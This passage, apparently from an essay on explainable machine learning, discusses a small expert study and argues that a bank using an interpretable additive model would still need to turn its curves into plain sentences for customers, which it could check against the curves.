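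The study is small, and the experts saw no plots from an additive model. State and colleagues think their conclusions also apply to interpretable models, because these too can be hard for ordinary customers to understand. This is plausible, since even data scientists often misread the plots. A bank using an additive model would probably still have to turn its curves into a few sentences about the customer, though it could check every sentence against the curves that produced the decision.
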